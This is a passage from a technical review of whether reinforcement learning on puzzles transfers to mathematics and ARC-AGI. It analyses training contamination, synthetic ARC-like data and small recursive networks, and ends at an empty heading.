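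Later experiments suggest that the model needs at least a little experience of combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of algebra problems extended the skill to longer chains if the fine-tuning had included two-part examples, but achieved nothing if it had not. Yuan and colleagues may have got a different result because they began reinforcement learning with chains of two, whereas this experiment began with chains of three to five. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of four text functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, whereas imitating worked chains reached about 40%, and further reinforcement learning raised this to 50%.

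A model that combines skills well may still fail to find a different kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained on programming tasks could combine what they had learned, but their scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a new approach. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, but kept failing on some deeply nested arrangements.

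### Models whose pretraining is known

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements like these. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, but solving the harder problems one replacement at a time took more tokens than that.

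On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that merge several rules, such as replacing "bae" with "a", and reused them on new problems. Most of these shortcuts were valid, although the reward did not require it. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts, because a successful answer can contain an invalid step, and imitation copies that step too.

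The model never reliably developed these shortcuts when its pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive reductions. Adding more reductions without grouping them into runs didn't help. So the model needed to see runs of reductions in pretraining, which reinforcement learning could then compress into shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step within the length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. In both experiments, though, the length limit created much of the difficulty, and the models learned faster procedures for tasks whose individual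 steps they already knew.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled both stages in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula

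R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

Here R is the pass@1 score, L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts human moves), N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Pretraining limits the results of reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

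Reinforcement learning was still a good use of compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that reinforcement learning needed to maximize pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But in the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 almost flat or slightly lower, and more pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did.

The move probabilities help explain this. On easy puzzles, training mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some rare correct moves into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Shen and colleagues describe the rare moves as nearly absent before training. This overstates how rare they were, because the description covers any move with a probability below 5%, and a move at 4% would turn up within 16 attempts about half the time.

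Longer pretraining also led to higher scores and faster gains in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Neither experiment tested transfer, since each used one subject throughout.

### What to expect from puzzles

Puzzle training should help most in subjects that pretraining covered well, whether it only brings out existing ability or teaches a model to combine skills. If it only brings out ability, the model has more to bring out in those subjects. If it teaches the model to combine skills, the model must already have those skills, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain the gains in *Logic-RL*. The larger gains in mathematics than in puzzles therefore don't favour either explanation.

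The two explanations differ more on which puzzles should help. If training only makes existing skills more reliable, other suitable data should work about as well as puzzles, and the trained model's advantage over the original should disappear when both get enough attempts at each problem. In SynLogic, adding puzzles to training on mathematics and code improved AIME results only a little, which fits this explanation. If models instead learn to combine skills, puzzles with several dependent steps should transfer better than simple exercises. Chained environments in RACES gave better results than single ones, although the chained runs also contained more tasks.

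The pencil-puzzle experiment is the best available test on mathematics, and Maniparambil and colleagues contrast its gain at pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) with Yue and colleagues' results. But 32 attempts is too few to settle whether training added ability, because starting models often overtook trained ones only with more attempts. Part of the gain also came from imitating a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues agree can add ability. A better test would give both the final model and the model from just after imitation 1,024 attempts at the same olympiad problems, and check the reasoning behind the rare successes.

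## ARC-AGI scores after training on other puzzles

ARC-AGI is a harder test of transfer than mathematics. Pretraining gives a model plenty of mathematical knowledge for later training to bring out, but ARC tasks require almost no knowledge. The solver also has to discover the rule in an ARC task, whereas most puzzles, such as Sudoku, state their rules. If puzzle training improves reasoning in general, ARC-AGI scores should rise even when no training puzzle resembles an ARC task.

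In the few experiments that come close to testing whether training on other puzzles improves ARC-AGI scores, the scores barely changed. The model trained on Enigmata scored much higher, at 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1, but its training included ARC tasks.

### ARC-style tasks in Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues tested some of their Reasoning Gym models on a category of ARC-style tasks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 6.49% before training, 4.18% after reinforcement learning on algebra and 4.26% after reinforcement learning on games. Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points.

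This category consists of three task generators and is separate from the official test. The first generator makes one-dimensional tasks from short rows of digits. For example, 0 0 0 2 9 2 3 4 4 0 becomes 2 9 2 3 4 4 0 0 0 0, and the model has to infer that every digit moves three places to the left. The second rotates and mirrors existing ARC tasks, and the third produces new examples of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Many of these rules could have appeared in a model's pretraining data.

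The two drops could easily be due to chance. If the test had 50 problems of each type and the model answered each three times, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. But a gain close to the one in algebra would have been obvious.

The games result is more relevant than the algebra result, since algebra exercises barely count as puzzles. However, learning on games levelled off early, so the model may have learned little that could transfer. Stojanovski and colleagues report no ARC score after algorithmic training. That score would have been useful because the training included rotating grids of numbers.

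### Enigmata's 32.8%

ByteDance Seed reports much higher scores for the model it trained on Enigmata, and compares them with those of leading models from early 2025.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (high) | 54.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 37.6% | 1.4% |
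| OpenAI o1 | 29.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The team gave each model four attempts at every task and averaged the results. The official test allows two attempts per task, so these scores aren't comparable with official ones. On a test of 120 tasks, the ARC-AGI-2 score of 0.6% would mean only about three correct answers in 480 attempts.

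The ARC-AGI-1 score is impressive for a model of this size, but it doesn't show transfer from other puzzles. None of Enigmata's 36 puzzle types is called ARC, according to the list in Sun and Meel's paper, but the training recipe adds the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to both the imitation learning and the reinforcement learning. Enigmata's results table labels ARC "In-Domain". ByteDance Seed's abstract gives the two scores without mentioning the ARC training tasks, so a reader of the abstract alone could easily mistake the scores for evidence of transfer.

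The other puzzles may still have contributed to the ARC-AGI scores. A run without ARC tasks would show whether they did, but ByteDance Seed doesn't report one. Two of its other comparisons provide limited and conflicting evidence.

In one version of the recipe, the team first trained the model on ARC tasks and AIME problems, then added Enigmata puzzles. The team reports that adding a small number of puzzles better preserved what the model had learned in the first phase, and that adding too many caused it to forget. If the puzzles had taught skills that ARC requires, we would expect ARC scores to improve in the second phase, but the team doesn't describe any improvement.

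The other comparison left three puzzle types (Countdown, Minesweeper and Light Up) out of the imitation data. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for a model that had imitated solutions to all the puzzles. With the two-phase recipe, the scores were 27.5% and 33.4%. So imitating solutions to unrelated puzzles may help a model learn from ARC tasks later. But AIME scores also fell, by 7 and 10 points, so the smaller data set may have produced a weaker model overall. Each score comes from a single training run.

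### ARC tasks in SynLogic and Guru

SynLogic has the same problem, since ARC-AGI is one of its 35 tasks. Liu and colleagues took the ARC-AGI and zebra puzzle data from existing collections, and wrote or generated the data for the other 33 tasks themselves. Their main results don't include an ARC score. Anyone who tests a SynLogic model on ARC would first need to check whether its training data included ARC tasks, especially for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose version of the suite leaves out eight of the tasks.

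Guru, the data set behind *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, contains about 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and tables. Its logic section draws on 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks and 3,400 tasks from BARC. BARC is a collection of about 200,000 ARC-style problems that a language model helped to create from 160 hand-picked programs.

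Even with this practice, the Guru models did poorly on a test of 400 ARC-AGI tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.3% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.6%. SimpleRL-32B, which started from the same base model as the larger Guru model but trained only on mathematics, scored 5.3%, solving about nine fewer tasks than that model.

Several features of Guru's training may explain why its models gained so much less from ARC tasks than Enigmata's did. ARC-style tasks make up at most about 5% of Guru's training data. The researchers also removed any problem that a stronger model failed in all 16 attempts, which probably excluded many of the harder ARC tasks. And the Guru models began reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, a step ByteDance Seed considered necessary because ARC was too hard to learn without it.

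A smaller Guru experiment is more useful as a test of transfer. The researchers trained separate models on 3,000 problems from each section and tested them on 200 ARC tasks with fairly short prompts. Training on sections other than logic gave "marginal to negligible gains" on ARC in both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. This is reasonably good evidence that training on mathematics, code or science helps little on ARC. It doesn't show whether training on other puzzles helps, because the only section with puzzles also included ARC tasks.

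A published answer from Guru-32B shows why very small gains on ARC mean little. The model identified that every example output was a 3 by 3 block of a single digit. It then chose 5 for the new grid because that digit was "present in a consistent pattern", without stating the rule. A model that identifies this format and then picks one of the nine non-zero digits at random will be right one time in nine.

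### Puzzle training without ARC tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, whose SSLogic method has language models write new puzzle types. The paper reports ARC-AGI-1 scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after several kinds of training, with one attempt at each of 419 problems. The table shows the scores and the number of correct answers after 240 training steps.

| Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | Correct answers |
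|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.4% | 6 |
| Original puzzles | 3.1% | 13 |
| New puzzles | 3.1% | 13 |
| Enigmata puzzles | 1.7% | 7 |
| New puzzles based on Enigmata | 1.9% | 8 |
| Old AIME problems | 3.8% | 16 |
| Old AIME problems and new puzzles | 1.9% | 8 |
| Old AIME problems, new puzzles and ARC-AGI tasks | 11.2% | 47 |

Training on puzzles alone added between one and seven correct answers. The largest gain is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance, and some of it could come from better formatting, since the starting model had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Scores also fluctuated during training: the model trained on new puzzles got 16 answers right at step 160, 21 at step 200 and 13 at step 240. Training on AIME problems worked at least as well as training on puzzles. Training on AIME problems and the new puzzles together produced half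 as many correct answers as AIME problems alone, though that difference could also be chance.

The Enigmata rows help to explain ByteDance Seed's result. Training a model on Enigmata's puzzles without any ARC tasks barely changed its ARC score, while adding ARC tasks to a different mixture raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 47. This suggests that most of ByteDance Seed's rise to 32.8% came from practice on ARC tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the Enigmata rows was a quarter of the size of ByteDance Seed's and wasn't first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

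Some of SSLogic's puzzles are somewhat like ARC's. About a fifth of the original puzzle types involve spatial reasoning. One shows a sequence of 3 by 3 grids in which a square moves one step at a time, and the solver must infer the pattern and answer a question about the next grid. If training that included such puzzles barely helped, training on riddles about knights and knaves seems even less likely to help. However, the original puzzles are in Chinese and the tests are in English, which may have reduced transfer.

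Starting with a stronger model didn't produce a gain either. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode solved 32 of the 419 problems before puzzle training, 16 after training on the original puzzles and 33 after training on the new ones.

### When ARC tasks are added to mathematics

Adding ARC tasks improved SSLogic's ARC score but lowered its mathematics scores. On five mathematics tests, the model trained on old AIME problems averaged 32.6%, and the one trained on AIME problems and new puzzles averaged 38.0%. Adding ARC tasks to that mixture lowered the average to 28.9%, about the same as after training on the new puzzles without any mathematics (28.4%).

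*Scaling the Scaling Logic* argues that ARC tasks reward a direct jump from input to output, so the model learns to skip the intermediate steps that mathematics needs. With ARC in the training mixture, the model's answers were noticeably shorter on average during training, and its use of words such as "wait" and "check" grew more slowly. The paper also cites work that treats ARC as a vision problem rather than a reasoning problem.

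The change in the mixture is a simpler explanation. AIME problems made up 50% of the training data before the researchers added ARC tasks and 18.5% afterwards, so the model got much less practice in mathematics. But the lost practice consisted of repetitions of the same AIME problems, which may not have been worth much, so the ARC tasks themselves could still have done some harm.

The paper says that ARC tasks lack explicit reasoning steps in their supervision, but this doesn't distinguish them from the other puzzles and the mathematics problems in this experiment. In every case, the model earned its reward only for the final answer. The shorter average answer also doesn't prove that the model became hastier at mathematics. If answers to ARC tasks are shorter than answers to AIME problems, replacing AIME problems with ARC tasks would lower the average even if the model's mathematics answers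 stayed the same length.

Results from other models also suggest that ARC tasks don't always have this effect. Enigmata's reinforcement learning also included ARC tasks, but its model's answers grew longer as rewards rose, and its AIME score barely changed. That model had already learned by imitation to write long solutions, which may have prevented the effect. In the Guru experiments, answers did become shorter when a model trained only on the logic section, but they also became shorter with training on code or tables, which contain no ARC tasks.

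ARC tasks may also have wasted some of the training. If a model solved every ARC task 1.4% of the time, about 89% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct answer and produce no update. In practice, the model probably solved a few tasks often and most of them never, but the effect would be similar. A useful control would keep mathematics at 18.5% and replace the ARC tasks with other tasks, such as more of the new puzzles. If the mathematics scores fell just as far, the ARC tasks would not be the cause.

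### What a clean test would look like

The SSLogic runs come closest to a clean test on official ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, some of them on puzzles that partly resemble ARC. The results make a large benefit unlikely for similar models. They provide much less evidence about stronger models, or about small improvements in reasoning that don't show up in the score.

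Such improvements could easily stay hidden, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model has found the rule and fills in each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will complete a 10 by 10 grid without a mistake 37% of the time, but a 30 by 30 grid only about once in 8,500 attempts. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when the grid size changed, even though the rule stayed the same. The models also solved some tasks only when they wrote a program for the rule instead of writing out the grid. A good experiment would therefore test both kinds of answer.

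It would also need a starting model that already solves perhaps a quarter of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so that the score has room to move in both directions. Researchers would then train separate copies for the same number of steps and with the same token limit:

- One copy would train on puzzles in words, such as knights and knaves, ciphers and Countdown, with no grids and no hidden rules to infer.
- Another would train on grid puzzles with stated rules, such as Sudoku and mazes. This would show whether familiarity with grids is enough to help.
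- A third would train on mathematics problems, to show whether puzzles have any special value.
- A fourth would only copy grids of various sizes. Any gain here would come from learning to write out a grid accurately in the required format.

A clearly larger improvement in the copy trained on word puzzles than in the copies trained on mathematics and on copying would be good evidence of transfer. For a model that solves a quarter of the tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on the 400 public evaluation tasks and more than 4 on the 100 semi-private ones. The public set is therefore better for comparing the copies, and the semi-private set can then confirm any large gain on tasks that aren't public. Each kind of training would also need several runs.

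As a first check, anyone with the *Logic-RL* model's weights could test it and its starting model on the same ARC-AGI-1 tasks, without any new training. Its reinforcement learning used only knights-and-knaves riddles, which contain no grids, so a clear gain would be hard to attribute to practice on ARC. No change would prove little, because the starting model would probably score close to zero.

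## ARC-AGI scores after training on ARC-like tasks

Training on ARC-like tasks raises ARC-AGI scores much more than training on other puzzles, and developers can train on many such tasks without seeing the hidden ones. Most of the systems that show this learned by imitating correct grids rather than by reinforcement learning. Their results still show how high a score such training can produce without transfer from other subjects.

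### Preparing for a hidden test

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to prepare a model for ARC tasks. A developer asks the model to write new tasks like the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer then repeats the cycle with the improved model, and can produce millions of tasks this way. Checking is easy if each task comes with a short program for its rule, because running the program gives the correct grid.

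With enough practice tasks, a model can train on most of the rules that the hidden tasks might use. Suppose, as a toy example, that each hidden task combined two of 50 basic operations, such as mirroring the grid or recolouring the largest object. There would be 2,500 possible sequences, and each would appear about 400 times in a million random tasks. The model could then recognise the rule in a hidden task instead of working it out, even though nobody had leaked the task. If each task combined four operations, there would be 6.25 million sequences, and a million random tasks would miss about 85% of them. This may be one reason why ARC-AGI-2, whose rules combine more steps, was harder to prepare for.

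A large collection of rules can also contain many duplicates. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, generated 89,600 candidate rules, each with a different program. When they ran the programs on test grids, 39% of the rules behaved the same way as another rule, in most cases after a rotation or reflection.

This kind of preparation only requires the hidden tasks to resemble the public ones, whereas contamination of mathematics tests involves copies of the test problems. In 2019, Chollet objected to tests for which a generator can supply unlimited practice, and the same objection now applies to his own test. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making hidden tasks unlike any public examples.

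### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC Prize believes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have already been densely sampled, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. A model guessing from ARC's ten colours would get both right about once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly learned the colour code in training and recognised the format.

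The quotation doesn't show how Gemini learned the code, whether Google generated ARC-like tasks for training, or whether the model had seen a hidden task. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so Gemini could have learned the code from web pages or software about ARC. Chollet and colleagues think the exposure helps models solve ARC tasks, but acknowledge they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether it was intentional.

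In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report preliminary experiments on public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced the digits that encode the grids with other symbols, even though the rules stayed the same, so the models depended partly on the usual encoding.

Practice on ARC could explain this, but so could the digits, because a model can order numbers and use that order in a rule. In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks in the same format. One task required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

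A correct grid doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct ConceptARC grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is rough, because people saw coloured pictures rather than digits, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

### Two versions of o3

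OpenAI disclosed that it had trained a preview version of o3 on ARC tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set when it sampled six answers per task, and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%.

The preview's training data included 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. The rules allow this, and 300 tasks are a sparse sample of possible ARC tasks. But OpenAI gave no details of how it used them, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the tasks helped.

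OpenAI said that it had not trained the version of o3 released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI, though the model had probably had some indirect exposure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

We can't attribute the drop from 75.7% to 53% to the lack of ARC tasks in its training, because the released o3 was also a different model, with less compute at test time and extra training for chat products. At medium effort, it gave no answer to seven of the 100 tasks, and these counted as wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, but these were probably easier than the rest.

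The released model still solved about half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks without direct training on ARC, far more than any of the small models trained on puzzles but not on ARC. General reasoning ability is a plausible explanation, although OpenAI has not published the training data.

Some accounts say that ARC Prize failed to reproduce an ARC-AGI-1 score that Alibaba's Qwen team claimed in 2025. The list of ARC Prize blog posts through May 2026 includes none on the subject. Even a confirmed failure would not show that Qwen had trained on ARC tasks, since different prompts or settings can also change a score.

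### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

Competition entries are more informative because the winners publish their methods. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, while the runner-up scored 16.53%.

NVARC trained a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters to write output grids directly. The 3.26 million training samples came from synthetic puzzles and existing ARC-style collections, and included altered copies of the same puzzles.

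The system also uses test-time training, which trains the model further on each hidden task before it answers. A common version hides one of the task's solved examples and trains the model to predict it from the others, then creates more exercises by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. NVARC follows the design of an earlier entry, which sampled several answers after test-time training and ranked them by the probability the model assigned them across different orientations of the grids.

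Other figures for NVARC come from different tests or versions, so its private-set score remains 24.03%. The team reported 27.64% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025, and the model it released later reached 29.72%. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released model on the semi-private set, where it averaged 28.96%.

Nguyen and Trinh then tried to improve the model with more data. Further training on 1,920 records of real tasks raised its average to 31.72%. Training on the same records plus 95,993 synthetic tasks gave 28.61%, so the synthetic tasks seem to have cancelled the benefit. Scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the synthetic tasks may not have done any harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

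One likely reason is that these synthetic tasks didn't look much like ARC-AGI-2. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and the typical input grid was about twice as large. Another possible reason is that NVARC's model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples, so more may not have helped much.

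Specialised models no longer have the best results under the competition's hardware and time limits. In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh reported 56.67% on the semi-private set using a program-checking tool and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general reasoning model. They removed many of the model's components to fit it into memory, and used ARC training tasks to help decide which to keep.

### Matching the practice to the test

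In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of synthetic data matters, using programs that generate new examples of public training tasks. One set of programs, Re-ARC, covers the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They used a coding model to write a second set, Re-ARC2, for the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and checked the results with programs, by eye and with another model.

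They then trained the same small network on each kind of data and tested it on ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation tasks, allowing two answers per task.

| Synthetic data | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| New examples of ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 28.5% |
| New examples of ARC-AGI-2 tasks | 37.2% |

Training on the ARC-AGI-2 data led to about ten more solved tasks than training on the ARC-AGI-1 data. Only one result is reported for the ARC-AGI-1 data, but repeated runs with the ARC-AGI-2 data varied by only about 2 points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

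The generated examples followed the rules of the training tasks, not those of the evaluation tasks, so the network must have learned something that carried over from some ARC rules to others. This is generalisation, but a narrow kind, because every task has the same format and draws on similar ideas.

It is less clear that the better result came from matching the data to the test. Re-ARC2 covers 1,000 rules and Re-ARC only 400, and most of the 1,000 seem to come from ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. Zhao and colleagues count 233 of the 1,000 as new to a network trained on ARC-AGI-1. Greater variety may therefore explain much of the gain, as it may in RLVE-Gym, where models trained on more puzzle types did better on held-out ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare training on 400 rules that appear only in ARC-AGI-1 with training on 400 new rules, once enough new ones exist.

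Synthetic data also raised the network's score on ARC-AGI-1 from about 65% to 81%. With longer training, it reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2, both on the public evaluation sets.

### Networks that know only ARC

Zhao and colleagues trained their network, CHARM, without language data. It belongs to a line of small networks that began with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. These networks start with random weights, train on coloured grids and repeatedly revise their answers.

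HRM gives each task an identifier linked to a list of learned numbers, and the network receives this identifier instead of the task's solved examples when it answers. During training, the network receives an input grid and an identifier and learns to produce the matching output grid, so the numbers come to represent the task's rule. The training data includes the solved examples of the evaluation tasks but not the test answers. HRM therefore learns each new task by training on it, much as NVARC does.

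The table gives scores on the public evaluation sets. The second column counts only the network's parameters, and the third adds the numbers stored for the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

| System | Parameters in the network | Parameters in total | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 27 million | 475 million | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 455 million | 45% | 8% |
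| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84% | 47% |

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected some drop from the public ARC-AGI-1 score of about 41%, because it had not matched the public and semi-private sets in difficulty. The drop was fairly large, but if HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, its score could have fallen to about 10% or less.

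HRM originally trained on 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, the 400 public training tasks and 160 from ConceptARC. When ARC Prize trained it on only the evaluation tasks, its public score fell from 41% to 31%, so about three quarters of the score did not depend on the other 560 tasks. Training on some evaluation tasks could still have improved the score on others. ARC Prize guessed that the score would fall to about 21% if a separate network trained on each task, but did not run that experiment.

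HRM's supposedly brain-inspired structure contributed little to its score. When ARC Prize gave an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size the same training, it scored within about 5 points of HRM. Letting the network revise its answer one time added 13 points.

CompressARC trains a separate network on each task. Each network starts with random weights and is trained for about 20 minutes to find a short description of the task's grids. A rule that explains all the examples takes less space than a list of every cell, so a short description may also predict the missing answer. The network's structure includes built-in knowledge of grids, but CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 without any practice on other tasks. A score at that level is therefore not evidence of extensive practice or general reasoning.

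The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplifies HRM and scores slightly higher with a smaller network. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version that scored 40% on the public evaluation tasks. It scored 0% when they gave it a blank or incorrect task identifier.

That result is less serious than it seems, because the identifier is TRM's only source of information about the rule. Removing it is like hiding the solved examples from a person. The more serious limitation is that TRM needs further training before it can attempt a new task, though Zhao and colleagues showed that this training can be very small. They kept a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 fixed and learned only a short list of numbers for each of 114 new ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the network solved about 11% of them.

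Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured how much TRM gained from voting. The usual procedure runs the network on 1,000 altered versions of each task and chooses the most common answer. A single run on the original version scored 29.25%, so voting added almost 11 points. Repeated revision added much less. With voting, accuracy was 38.25% after the first round of revision and 40.5% after the last. Revision may still have mattered during training, as it did for HRM.

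Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared TRM with a network that makes only one pass. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored 44.6% and the one-pass network scored 33.5%. Their TRM score is identical to the published one, so it may not come from a new run, although they say they retrained the model. On ARC-AGI-2, their version of TRM scored 2.5%, compared with the published 8%. Small networks of this kind can evidently do quite well on ARC-AGI-1 without many rounds of revision, but their ARC-AGI-2 results depend heavily on training details.

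### High scores without wider reasoning

An ARC-AGI score is a poor measure of general reasoning. On the same 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, HRM scored 32% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% at low effort, though the gap could partly be chance. HRM scored higher even though it can't read text, while o4-mini can also solve mathematics problems and write programs.

The contrast is even larger on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model scored 24% on the private set, while the released o3 scored 2.9% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize matched to the private set in difficulty. NVARC's system cost about $0.20 per task, and o3 cost $2.52. The higher score does not show that NVARC's model was the better general reasoner, because it was trained on ARC-like puzzles and then trained again on every test task. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, o3 had neither kind of training.

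These examples don't imply that a language model with a high score lacks general ability. It could have reached that score through practice, better reasoning or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

*PotARCin* tested models on public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks with five additional exercises per rule, covering definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low effort, produced the correct output grid 89.1% of the time but passed all five exercises on only 58.2% of tasks. Part of this gap arises because five exercises give the model more chances to fail. It passed each exercise between 76% and 88% of the time, and if its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 40% of tasks. The result suggests that the model understood many of the rules well, but that the usual score overstates how reliably it could use them.

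A more direct test is whether training on ARC improves anything else. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, adding ARC tasks to the reinforcement learning raised the ARC-AGI-1 score several-fold, but the model got worse at mathematics, perhaps only because it was trained on less of it.

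## What frontier models' ARC-AGI scores show

The best commercial models now solve more than 90% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Some also score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed to be harder to prepare for. These scores are good evidence that the models can work out unfamiliar rules, but the companies have not published what they trained the models on, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of puzzle training.

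### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small turn-based video game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. *Schema* (2026) describes the public game LS20, in which the player has to rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal, using refuelling stations that each work only once. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes another, FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

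The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game's first level is easy so that players can learn the controls, and later levels combine what they have learned. ARC Prize aimed for random play to solve each later level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for competitions. ARC-AGI-2 offered 1,000 public training tasks that resembled the hidden ones. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration, and ARC Prize deliberately gave the other 110 games different mechanics. Generating thousands of variations on the public games would therefore give a developer much less useful practice than doing the same with ARC-AGI-2's training tasks.

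### How the scoring works

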